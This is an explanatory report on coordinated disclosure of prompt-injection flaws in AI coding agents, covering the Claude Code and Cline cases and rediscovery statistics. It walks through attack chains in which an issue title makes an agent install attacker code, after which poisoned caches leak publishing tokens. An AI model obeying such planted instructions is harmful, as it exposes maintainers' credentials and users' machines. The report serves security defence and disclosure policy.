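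The flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316, came from a list of approved sites, as did part of EchoLeak. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, so Claude Code could fetch files from it without asking the user. An attacker who planted instructions could use the pattern of those requests to extract data. Novee reported this flaw too, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists no known exploitation.

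The severity scores are a poor guide to which of the two flaws is worse. Google's flaw scored 10.0 on version 4 of the CVSS scale and 7.8 on version 3, while Anthropic's scored 6.0 on version 4 and 9.1 on version 3.1. A security team that fixes only critical flaws would fix a different one depending on which version it uses.

Novee presented its research at the Black Hat security conference in August. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise a project's automated development. According to SC Media, the affected agents included OpenAI's Codex and agents from Anthropic and Google.

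These notices are an improvement, at least for Anthropic and Google. But each covers a mistake that a new version could fix, one an overly trusting default and the other an overly broad list. The description of CVE-2026-54316 treats the attacker's ability to plant instructions as a precondition, and the CVE covers only what the attacker could do next. Vendors seem more willing to issue a CVE when they have a complete fix, which leaves out many prompt injections, including two of the three that Guan reported. GitHub's case is harder to excuse on these grounds, because its filter was a specific protection that failed. Anthropic has since hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek, which at least makes someone responsible for such decisions.

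### Should researchers keep prompt injections private?

Guan wanted the vendors to treat his findings more like ordinary vulnerabilities. Michael Bargury, who writes the security blog mbgsec, thinks that is the wrong approach to most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that private reporting makes sense when the vendor can fix the flaw, and that vendors cannot fix prompt injection. If they block one wording, someone finds another, often on the same day. Announcing a fix then does harm because users relax while the danger remains.

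Bargury sees a successful prompt injection as evidence that the vendor chose to accept more risk in exchange for a more capable agent. An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for anyone who takes control of it. Users deserve to know how much risk the vendor has accepted for them, and he believes vivid public examples show them this better than general warnings. Publicity also puts pressure on vendors that might otherwise add powerful features too quickly.

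He compares prompt injections to malware. Any general-purpose computer can run harmful programs, so when security firms find a new one, they share it, or a fingerprint of it, as fast as they can so that others can recognise it. They do not report it privately to Microsoft or Apple and wait for a patch, and nobody considers malware fixed because one sample is on a blocklist.

Two of the responses to Comment and Control fit his description well. Anthropic blocked one command and Google added wording to a prompt, but neither removed the access that made the attack dangerous. Guan waited about six months after reporting to Anthropic to publish. Users had no warning during that time, and when he published, Anthropic's agent still had broader access than its task required.

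Vendors cannot yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, but they can often block what those instructions would achieve, so the claim that prompt injection "can't be fixed" is too broad. Willison (2026) describes a July case involving Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which could visit only addresses the user had typed, addresses from its search results and links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher used the permission to follow links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that permission, which closed the route regardless of how an attacker worded the instructions. The company paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem.

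Bargury accepts this. He writes that disclosure still has a place when a vendor has unknowingly made a risky choice, and that reports should address an agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt. This narrows the disagreement but leaves open who decides which kind of flaw a report describes. GitHub first dismissed its flaw as a known issue, and called it an architectural limitation only after Guan objected and the company reopened the report. By Bargury's standard, architectural flaws are the most worth reporting. The person who finds a flaw may also be unable to tell at first which kind it is, since the same demonstration can expose both a model that follows instructions from strangers and a permission that the vendor could quickly remove.

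The comparison with malware also has a weakness. Most of the malware that security firms share is already in circulation, so sharing it tells attackers little, but a prompt that a researcher has just invented may be new to them. Firms can also share malware fingerprints, which are short codes that identify a file without containing a working copy of it. A fingerprint of a prompt would be almost useless, because changing one word would defeat it. A researcher would usually have to publish something close to the attack itself to help defenders recognise it.

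*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides some evidence of how much that would help attackers. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal credentials, and nineteen targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

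Guan's article did not set off an obvious wave of imitators. Nakibly and Babo found eleven attacks from before June, all of which predate the article. They found 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, the months for which their coverage of new issues and pull requests was complete. Eleven of the 15 in June were near-identical issues that one account filed in its own projects on a single day. Total new issues and pull requests rose by 55% over the same four months.

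This evidence is weaker than it looks. The records from before June cover only a sample of GitHub, so they are not a reliable baseline. The search also counted only hidden text, so it would have missed anyone who copied Guan's attack on Anthropic's agent, which used the visible title of a pull request. A low number of attempts is also little indication of the damage from each one. A flaw of this kind helped an attacker publish an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline.

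Attackers can also learn a lot without published research. Nine of the 43 attacks named tools or output fields specific to the agent they targeted, so the attackers had read the project's public workflow files. Thirty-four of the 43 attacks were also still publicly available online and intact on 10 November 2026. Only one of the projects that outsiders attacked had removed the attack text.

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five recent models with simulated tools. Four models carried out none of them. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, at least partly carried out eight. Projects that run an agent on every new issue have good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so this result may matter more in practice than the other four. The researchers tried each attack only once per model, so they could have missed attacks that work only occasionally. When they removed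 the hidden text before the model read the issue, none of the attacks worked.

Nakibly and Babo published every attack they found, along with their detection tool, which is close to what Bargury recommends. The objection that publication arms attackers hardly applies here, because attackers had already written and posted most of these texts. Developers need such examples to build filters for planted instructions, and Ravia described them as scarce when he wrote about EchoLeak. The case for immediate publication is much stronger for attacks found in use than for ones a researcher has just devised.

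Publicity alone does not get flaws fixed, however. Of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed, other people had already reported 153, and the projects had not fixed them. The team chose 187 previously unknown flaws to report first, mostly in projects that seemed active, but found no private way to report 102 of them. It withheld the technical details and asked those projects to set up a private channel. In all, 26 maintainers replied, and 24 of the cases ended in a fix or an acceptance of the flaw.

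An embargo can be useful if the vendor uses it to remove a dangerous permission. Wang and colleagues found that Google's own example workflow for sorting issues was exploitable and that Google's component had no default limit on who could start the agent. Google fixed the problem after they reported it. If they had published first, every project that had copied the example would have been exposed before a safer version existed. Anthropic could have used the time after Guan's report to give its reviewer only the tools it needed, but it blocked a single command instead.

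A vendor can also warn its users during an embargo. Maintainers of GitHub projects can do more with a warning than Copilot's customers could with EchoLeak, because they control which events start an agent, which credentials its workflow holds and, often, which tools it can use. In late 2025 Anthropic could have told them to keep secrets away from any agent that reads strangers' text, without revealing how Guan's attack worked. Maintainers could have done this the same day, even if they had pinned an old version.

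## Cline: an unanswered report and a real attack

Anthropic, Google and GitHub at least answered the people who reported flaws in their agents. Cline, a company whose open-source coding assistant has more than five million installs, left a report of a similar flaw unanswered for 39 days. An attacker obtained a credential for publishing Cline's software and used it in February 2026 to install an unwanted program on users' machines.

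The flaw was in a GitHub workflow that Cline's developers used, not in the assistant itself. People who had installed the assistant therefore had no setting to change and little reason to look for a problem in the workflow.

### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

On 21 December 2025 Cline set up a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude Code whenever anyone opened an issue. The agent was supposed to investigate and reply, saving the maintainers time. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), explains how an attacker could abuse this workflow. It copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run commands. An attacker could therefore write a title telling the agent to install a supposed helper program before continuing its task. The installation would run the attacker's code before the model could inspect it. When Khan tried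 this on a copy of the project, the agent complied every time.

That alone gained the attacker little. Cline had restricted what the workflow could do, and the only secret the attacker could reach directly was a key to Anthropic's model. But workflows in a GitHub project can share a cache, a store of files that they reuse to save time. The workflow that sorted issues shared one with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could replace the stored files with altered ones and wait for the nightly run to load them. The attacker's code would then have access to the credentials for publishing Cline on the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, which distribute extensions for code editors, and on npm, which distributes Cline's command-line version.

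Cline used these credentials for the nightly version, but they also worked for the main version, because the two marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline used one npm package for both versions. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore have used an issue title to push an update to every Cline user.

Khan notes that each technique in the chain was already well known. The agent gave attackers an easier way in, since they would previously have had to contribute code or take over a maintainer's account. Cline could have blocked this route by not letting the agent run commands or edit files, neither of which it needed to do to sort issues.

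### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and emailed Cline's security address the same day. On 8 January he wrote to one of Cline's developers, after another researcher had tried to help by asking the team on Discord. On 18 January he messaged Cline's chief executive on X. On 7 February he emailed the company again and received only a ticket number. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

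Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that nobody dealt with the report until Khan went public, but gives no reason. In a message to Khan, the company called its response time unacceptable. The flaw was not hard to fix, because Cline only had to delete some files it could do without.

Cline had reason to know that its reporting channels did not work. According to Embrace The Red's *Cline*, a researcher had used the same GitHub form on 29 May 2025 to report that Cline could leak a user's files through an image address. After 35 days without a response, the researcher opened a public issue saying that nobody was reading security reports. Cline closed it the same day without discussing a fix. The researcher published after more than 90 days, with the flaw still open.

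Mindgard had a similar experience. It reported four flaws on 27 August 2025, three of which it considered critical, and sent three emails that nobody answered. On 28 October it asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cline, and a vice president replied the next day. Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), published on 18 November, lists all the unanswered messages. Six weeks later Khan sent his report through the same GitHub form.

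### Who learned what from whom

Michael Bargury, who had argued against private reporting for most prompt injections, investigated the attack with an AI agent built for security work. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports that an account named glthub-actions, with an "l" where "github" has an "i", opened a hostile issue on Cline's project on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. That date ruled out his initial suspicion that somebody had read Khan's article and struck before Cline could fix the flaw. The account closed the issue within about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". The issue no longer exists on GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from a public archive of GitHub activity.

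Bargury noted in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* that the title was the same as one from Khan's proof of concept. Khan had tested the attack on a copy of the project to avoid interfering with the real one. But the copy was public, and from 2 January anyone could read the test issues in it. Khan told Bargury that it had been "public until recently". Khan's own article mentions the copy but not that it was public.

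Khan had already suspected an intruder. He regularly checked the public records of Cline's workflows and saw that nightly releases had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. The failures resembled those caused by a cache-tampering tool he had released himself. He could not tell whether the intruder was a criminal or another researcher, or whether they had come in through the issue workflow. He also noted that the security firm Aikido had publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, under the name PromptPwnd.

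| Date in 2026 | Khan and Cline | Attacker or attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 January | Khan reports the flaw and tests it in a public copy of the project | |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan follows up and gets no reply | |
| 28 January | | An account opens an issue on Cline's project with Khan's test wording |
| 31 January–3 February | | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 7 February | Khan sends a last email | |
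| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflows but deletes the wrong npm token | |
| 10 February | Khan forwards a warning to Cline | Someone tells Khan by email that stolen credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked every credential | |
| 17 February | Cline releases a clean version and revokes the right token | Someone publishes an altered release |

The attacker almost certainly copied Khan's tests. The archive dates the January issue, Khan has confirmed that his tests were visible, and two people are unlikely to write the same sentence independently. It is less clear how the attacker found the tests, but Bargury thinks the attacker was probably watching Khan's activity on GitHub.

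The theft also very probably came before Khan's article. Someone who learned of the flaw from the article had about half an hour to open an issue before Cline removed the workflow, and then still needed a nightly release to load the altered files.

The link between the January issue and the February release is the weakest part of this account. Bargury attributes the whole attack to glthub-actions, but the published evidence does not show that the same person opened the issue, sent the anonymous email and published the altered release. Whoever stole the credentials could have passed them to someone else. Cline's post-mortem does not resolve this, because it neither dates the theft nor mentions the January issue.

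Bargury believes the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter. In the two days before the attack on Cline, its user had tried a different technique on a test project of New Relic, a software monitoring company. Other people also seemed to be hunting for bounties there. The harmless program in the altered release fits this theory. But a hunter acting in good faith would have told Cline about the flaw and not installed anything on strangers' computers.

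Other researchers could easily repeat Khan's mistake. Issues in a public GitHub project are visible to everyone, and outside archives keep them after their authors delete them. A private copy would have hidden the test issues. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* warns that just knowing which component has a flaw can be enough for a determined person to find it, and advises finders to consider publishing sooner after even a partial leak. Khan's test issues revealed much more than that, but to follow this advice he would have had to realise that someone was reading them.

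### The token that still worked

On 9 February, Cline began replacing its publishing credentials. By its own account, it succeeded for the two extension marketplaces. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the stolen one active. Staff then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens even though the stolen one still worked.

Cline had a second chance the next day, when an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for npm and Open VSX. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had revoked everything. It had also audited every release since 21 December, found no unauthorised ones and concluded that users did not need to do anything. The audit was a reasonable way to check whether anyone had published with a stolen credential, but it could not show whether someone still could.

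The email was right about npm. We don't know if it was right about Open VSX, because Cline maintains that it had replaced that credential the day before. An Open VSX credential would have been more dangerous than the npm one, because an attacker could have used it to update the editor extension.

Khan had advised users to turn off automatic updates until Cline confirmed that they were safe. Cline's reply looked like that confirmation, so a careful user might have turned them back on shortly before the altered release came out.

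That release appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. A monitoring service run by the security firm StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later, according to Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. Cline's earlier releases had come from an automated system that attaches a record of where it built each package, but someone had published this one by hand, without that record. The stolen token let the attacker bypass the safer automated system, as Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* explains. Cline had adopted that system without disabling the older publishing method it was meant to replace.

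Despite the early alert, the release stayed available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline then revoked the right token and made the automated system the only way to publish on npm. Its staff must now test revoked credentials directly instead of relying on a management page. The company also removed its AI workflows for issues and promised to monitor its security inbox and set time limits for responses. It now has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page with a reporting programme.

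Later flaws offer mixed evidence on whether this has helped. According to Rapid7, Cline fixed CVE-2026-59723 in version 3.0.30, but Rapid7 knew of no patch for CVE-2026-44211 when that flaw became public.

### Silence, publication or the failed token change

Cline's failure to respond to the report is the best single explanation of the harm. If Cline had read the report in the first 26 days, it could have deleted the workflow before the attack on 28 January. Nobody could then have stolen the credentials this way, and it would not have mattered which token Cline deleted in February.

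It is easy to get the impression that Khan's article caused the attack. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after he published. But the vulnerable workflow was gone by then, and the attacker used a token that someone had almost certainly stolen earlier. (Snyk, a security company, is also a partner of Cline.)

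The article may have affected the timing. Anyone who held the credentials now knew that Cline was about to replace them, and the anonymous email arrived a day later. Even so, publication probably reduced the harm. It led Cline to remove the workflow and replace the two marketplace credentials, which could have been used to reach far more users than the npm token. Without it, the thief would have kept all three, and Cline had shown no sign of noticing.

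The failed token change was the last point at which Cline could have prevented the altered release. Its staff were under pressure because they were replacing credentials while a description of the attack was already public. Haste may explain why they deleted the wrong token on 9 February, but it is a weaker excuse for their response on 11 February, when they had a specific warning that a stolen token still worked. Cline later told Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully.

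Khan's public tests also contributed, by saving the attacker the work of finding a wording that Claude would obey. They would have done no harm if Cline had acted on his report within a few weeks. The attacker might have succeeded without them, since Cline's workflow file was public and the attacker was already looking for weak workflows elsewhere. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) describes the same pattern in Google's Gemini CLI, where a hostile issue title could make the agent reveal secrets.

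### What an earlier deadline or a coordinator could have changed

The attack came 27 days after the report, before any of the usual disclosure deadlines. CERT/CC's 45-day limit would have expired on 15 February and a 90-day limit on 1 April. Even the 30-day limit that Project Zero will adopt in 2028 would have expired on 31 January, three days after the attack.

If Khan had published on 15 January, after two weeks without an answer, and Cline had reacted as quickly as it did in February, Cline would have removed the workflow almost two weeks before the attack. But Khan could not have known that Cline would react within half an hour. If he had published while Cline's staff were asleep, an attacker could have used his description that same night.

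A two-week limit would also be a bad general rule. It suited this flaw because Cline could switch off the vulnerable workflow without taking anything away from its users, an option Microsoft did not have with EchoLeak.

Publishing only a warning would have been difficult. If Khan had told users that Cline's release process was unsafe, he would have directed attackers to workflow files that anyone could read.

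CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets no waiting period for a finder who cannot reach a vendor. The finder may publish or bring in a coordinator, and CERT/CC says that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after someone publishes a flaw or two without them. CERT/CC considers the embargo over once there is evidence that attackers are using a flaw, and it wants everyone involved to publish whatever advice they have. By that standard, Khan could have published as soon as he saw the suspicious failures. He does not say when he noticed them, and the credentials may already have been stolen by then.

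Some finders build this into their deadlines. The security firm VulnCheck cuts its limit from 120 days to seven if it sees exploitation, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. A seven-day limit would have ended on 7 February if counted from the first failed release, or on 10 February if counted from the last, which is about when Khan published.

Khan's timeline doesn't mention approaching a coordinator. CERT/CC might have known someone at Cline, or might have got more attention than a stranger's email. But if Khan had turned to it on 18 January, when he wrote to the chief executive, it would have had only ten days to reach Cline before the attack. It first checks each report and may decline to help, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If it takes a case, it plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, which here would have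 meant early March unless it learned of the exploitation.

A coordinator cannot force a vendor to respond either. In 2026, CERT/CC handled a flaw that let attackers run commands through MS-Agent, a framework for building AI agents. According to VPNCentral's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands*, the vendor provided neither a patch nor a statement, and CERT/CC disclosed the flaw anyway.

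A vendor can stay silent even after an intermediary delivers a report, as happened with the AI code editor Cursor. Mindgard found that on Windows, Cursor would run a program planted in a project as soon as a user opened the project. Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025, and in January HackerOne reproduced it and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard's requests for updates then went unanswered for months, so it published its findings in *Cursor 0day* (2026) on 14 July 2026, when the flaw was still present. Cursor responded publicly only after that, as Mindgard recounts in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026).

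### If the payload had been harmful

Apart from its version number, the altered release differed from the previous version of Cline only in that it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer.

OpenClaw probably sat unused on most machines until someone removed it. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rates the impact as low and points out that the installation did not set up or start the background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). His assessment is more convincing than Cline's view that OpenClaw is harmless or Likhith's view that it is particularly dangerous to install in secret. Likhith is concerned that OpenClaw can run permanently in the background with access to the user's credentials, and that older versions had a serious flaw that let an attacker take control of it. The altered release, however, fetched the latest version,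 and OpenClaw's developers had fixed that flaw some weeks before.

The attacker could have made the same release run any other code with the user's permissions. Developers' computers often hold passwords, access keys and unpublished source code, and a malicious program could have copied these within seconds of installation. Withdrawing the release eight hours later would have protected people who had not yet installed it, but everyone else would have had to replace their credentials. The number of victims is hard to estimate because automated systems account for some of the 4,000 downloads.

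Other attackers have since done this. In September 2026 someone altered two packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents, to steal passwords and keys. The attackers got the publishing tokens through MemTensor's release workflows on GitHub, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). On 29 October a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's own marketplace for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the copy gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a connection that would let the attacker back in.

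Cline's official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the February incident as low severity. It covers the altered release, and the rating is fair for the program that users received. Bargury, who is judging the theft, objects that an attacker who can publish a company's software has about as much power as an attacker can get.

The theft could have affected many more people than the release did. If someone took the credentials when the nightly releases failed, that person could have published an update to Cline's editor extension at any time from about 31 January to 9 February, and many users would have received it automatically. Cline found no unauthorised version of the extension from that period, so whoever had the credentials apparently chose not to publish one.

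## When a second person finds the same flaw: prompt injection in 2022 and disclosure deadlines in 2026

On 3 May 2022 Jon Cefalu of the AI safety startup Preamble discovered that when he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to classify pieces of text, it followed instructions inside the text instead. This was prompt injection, the attack behind EchoLeak, Comment and Control, and the theft from Cline. He reported it privately to OpenAI the same day.

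OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. Its timeline ends there and includes no fix.

By then someone else had thought of the attack. On 13 May a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack?" Willison, who gave the attack the same name four months later, now credits this user with coining the term.

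The wider public learned of it in September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates the end of the secrecy to a tweet in which Riley Goodside showed the attack working. Willison found that the same trick could make GPT-3 reveal the instructions its developer had written. Twitter users soon tried it on a bot that the jobs site Remoteli.io ran on GPT-3, and made it post ridiculous statements. Hundreds of people joined in and the bot shut down, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The report adds that Preamble had described the problem in an academic paper days before.

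Preamble published its report to OpenAI on 22 September, 142 days after sending it. In a comment on security technologist Bruce Schneier's post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), Cefalu said Preamble published the report because the attack was in the news and people were now using it.

### What the secrecy achieved

The embargo did not lead to a fix. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that the flaw had no quick remedy and was still there when others found it. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote on 16 September that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

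The secrecy kept working examples out of circulation over the summer, and the rush to attack the Remoteli.io bot suggests that this delayed some mischief. But the developers building products on GPT-3, who most needed to know about the problem, learned of it from Twitter at the same time as attackers did. If Preamble had published in May, a developer could have decided not to let a bot answer strangers in public, or could have tried Preamble's own suggestions.

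Neither choice would have made a large difference in 2022. The bot could only post tweets, so the worst result was embarrassment. The same flaw in an assistant with access to a company's email is much more serious, and its vendor would have more reason to ask for secrecy and more customers to warn.

Preamble's experience is a small example of rediscovery, in which a second person independently finds the same flaw. The second person appeared ten days after the first and seems to have meant no harm. An embargo depends on the second person being harmless or late, and a simple model helps show how much of this is luck.

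### The odds that a well-meaning person is first

Suppose well-meaning people find a flaw at an average rate of *r* times a year and attackers at a rate of *a*, and that the two groups search independently and are as likely to succeed on one day as on any other. The probability that a well-meaning person finds the flaw first is then *r*/(*r* + *a*).

If that person reports the flaw and the vendor takes *d* years to fix it, an attacker may still find it in the meantime. The chance that no attacker has found it shrinks by the same proportion each day, reaching exp(−*ad*) by the end of the embargo. The chance that at least one attacker finds it is therefore 1 − exp(−*ad*).

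If *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.25, well-meaning people find a flaw about once a year and attackers about once every four years. These rates are invented, but they seem fairly favourable to defenders. A well-meaning person finds the flaw first 80% of the time, and an attacker finds it during a 90-day embargo about 6% of the time. A five-month embargo, as with EchoLeak, raises that to about 10%.

The odds look worse for a product with many flaws. If it has 20, the chance that well-meaning people find them all first is 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1%. On average, attackers would find four of them first. Because an attacker may need only one flaw, a user who relies on friendly discovery needs it to succeed every time.

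Now suppose AI makes both groups ten times faster. The 80% does not change, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. But the risk during a 90-day embargo rises from 6% to 46%.

| | Invented rates | Both ten times faster | Both ten times faster, fix in 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning person finds the flaw first | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Length of embargo | 90 days | 90 days | 9 days |
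| Attacker finds it during the embargo | 6% | 46% | 6% |
| Attacker finds it at some point before the fix | 25% | 57% | 25% |
| Average time from release to fix | About 15 months | About 4 months | About 6 weeks |

The last row gives the time from the product's release until a well-meaning person has found the flaw and the vendor has fixed it. Faster searching has a benefit here, because flaws that once went unfound for a year are now found in weeks. An attacker is more likely to find each flaw before the fix but has less time to use it. Vendors would restore the original odds if they also fixed flaws ten times faster, and much of the 2026 dispute is about whether they can.

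### Where the model could go wrong

AI might not help both sides equally. If it makes only the well-meaning finders ten times faster, they find the flaw first 98% of the time. If it speeds up only the attackers by the same factor, that figure falls to 29%. Defenders have the source code of their own products and can test before release, while attackers don't have to write a careful report, wait for a reply or follow a vendor's rules on what they may test. Nobody has good measurements of which side AI helps more.

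The two searches may also not be independent. The attacker who copied Khan's test against Cline didn't need to discover anything because Khan's work was visible. Two people who use the same AI model to search the same code are likely to find the same flaws, which makes rediscovery during an embargo more probable than the formula would give.

People also don't search for flaws at a constant rate. Hundreds of people attacked the Remoteli.io bot within about a day because they had just read how to do it. Any published flaw can lead researchers and attackers to look for similar ones.

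Some flaws are much easier to find than others. This matters especially for the embargo, because a flaw that someone has just found is more likely than average to be an easy one. It also affects the 1% figure for 20 flaws, which assumes that the flaws are independent and have the same odds. If well-meaning people instead always found the flaws first in half of all products, and did so 60% of the time in the others, the average would still be 80%, but half of the products would come through all 20 flaws safely. Users of the other half would almost certainly be exposed, and users could not easily tell which half their product was in.

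The model also assumes that repair begins when a well-meaning person finds the flaw, but Cline ignored the report it received and OpenAI had no fix available. An attacker who finds a flaw may never use it, or may save it for a few valuable targets. The 6% and 46% are the chances that an attacker knows about the flaw, so the chance that any given user is harmed by it is lower.

### What the measurements say

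Two research teams tried to measure rediscovery in 2017, before language models could search for flaws. Both studied ordinary software, but their estimates were quite different.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to the private stock of a group that finds flaws and builds exploits, programs that take advantage of them. The stock held more than 200 exploits, collected between 2002 and 2016, for zero-day flaws, which have no public fix. The researchers checked what share of these flaws other people had since found and made public. The median was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% over a year, and 40% over the full 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter survived no longer than about a year and a half.

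Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and internal bug records instead. They took 2,679 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had reports from at least two different parties. The answer was 12.7% overall:

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
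| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year, according to the abstract in Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-day flaws that people detect in use each year. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted that Google's automated testing system had filed many of the Chrome duplicates, and that the claim about government flaws was only a thought experiment. They then checked the duplicates by hand.

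Much of the gap between the two studies comes from who was searching. The exploit builders RAND studied wanted flaws that would stay secret for years, and they may have looked in different places from people who report bugs. Ablon and Bogart point out that manual analysis often turns up different flaws from fuzzing (feeding a program junk input until it crashes). Bug reporters often use the same tools as one another, and AI-assisted searchers probably resemble them more than the exploit builders in this respect.

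Neither study measured the number that matters most for an embargo, the rate at which attackers find a flaw that a vendor already knows about. Both probably undercount rediscoveries. RAND could count only those that became public, so it missed any attacker who stayed quiet. Herr and colleagues could count only people who reported what they found, and only until a fix came out, because a duplicate report earns nothing after that. Vendors also keep poor records of duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

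The data differ most from the simple model in timing. Herr and colleagues found that 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws were reported a second time within a month of the first report. These early duplicates made up more than 60% of all the rediscovery they saw. If attackers rediscovered flaws at a rate of 0.25 a year, they would find only about 2% in a month. The data cover people who reported flaws, so they do not show that attackers are this quick. But if attackers follow the same pattern, much of the danger comes early, and cutting a deadline from 90 days to 60 would remove little of it.

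Severity may also affect how often a second person finds a flaw. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier. If this pattern holds generally, a vendor that fixes moderate flaws last is delaying work on the ones other people are most likely to find.

### Whether finding flaws helps at all

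Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, from the mid-2000s, presents the argument that reporting flaws could do more harm than good. Attackers study published flaws and use them against people who have not installed the fix. If nobody else would have found a flaw, its finder could have prevented those attacks by saying nothing.

Rescorla turned this into a test. Let *p* be the chance that someone rediscovers the flaw, *C*priv the cost of attacks by the few who know of it before it becomes public, and *C*pub the cost of attacks after publication. If the finder reports the flaw, the cost is *C*pub. If the finder stays silent, the cost is *C*priv + *C*pub if someone rediscovers the flaw and zero if no one does. Reporting therefore reduces the expected cost of attacks only if *p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) is greater than *C*pub. He assumed that anyone who rediscovered the flaw would be an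 attacker, which favours reporting.

If *p* is 40%, RAND's figure for 14 years, secret attacks would have to do at least one and a half times as much damage as public ones to pass the test. At 12.7%, they would have to do about seven times as much. Rescorla expected *p* to be small because he could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a steady rate, as if the supply were endless. In that case, fixing one flaw leaves attackers with about as many as before.

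Andy Ozment replied by counting the Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder. As Herr and colleagues recount, he put rediscovery at just under 8%, which was too high to dismiss. Ozment and Stuart Schechter later studied the operating system OpenBSD and found that reports of flaws in its old code declined slowly over the years, apparently because finding and fixing flaws had left fewer to discover.

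Dan Geer, a security analyst, framed the disagreement as a question of whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair makes a product noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one finds another. The low overlap RAND found does not settle the question. Ablon and Bogart note that two parties might rarely find the same flaw either because there are so many or because each one is very hard to find.

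In AI agents, the wordings that can make a model obey a stranger are dense, while the routes by which an agent can send data out, such as the approved sites from which Copilot may load images, are much sparser. By this reasoning, an embargo makes sense for a report about a route or a permission, but usually not for a report about one more wording.

Rescorla's argument is also weaker for a hosted assistant. He assumed that a patch and its announcement come out together and that many users are slow to install the patch, which makes *C*pub large. When the vendor repairs its own servers before anyone publishes, few unpatched users are left to attack. His argument is stronger for coding agents that people install themselves, especially if they pin an old version.

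### What happened in 2026

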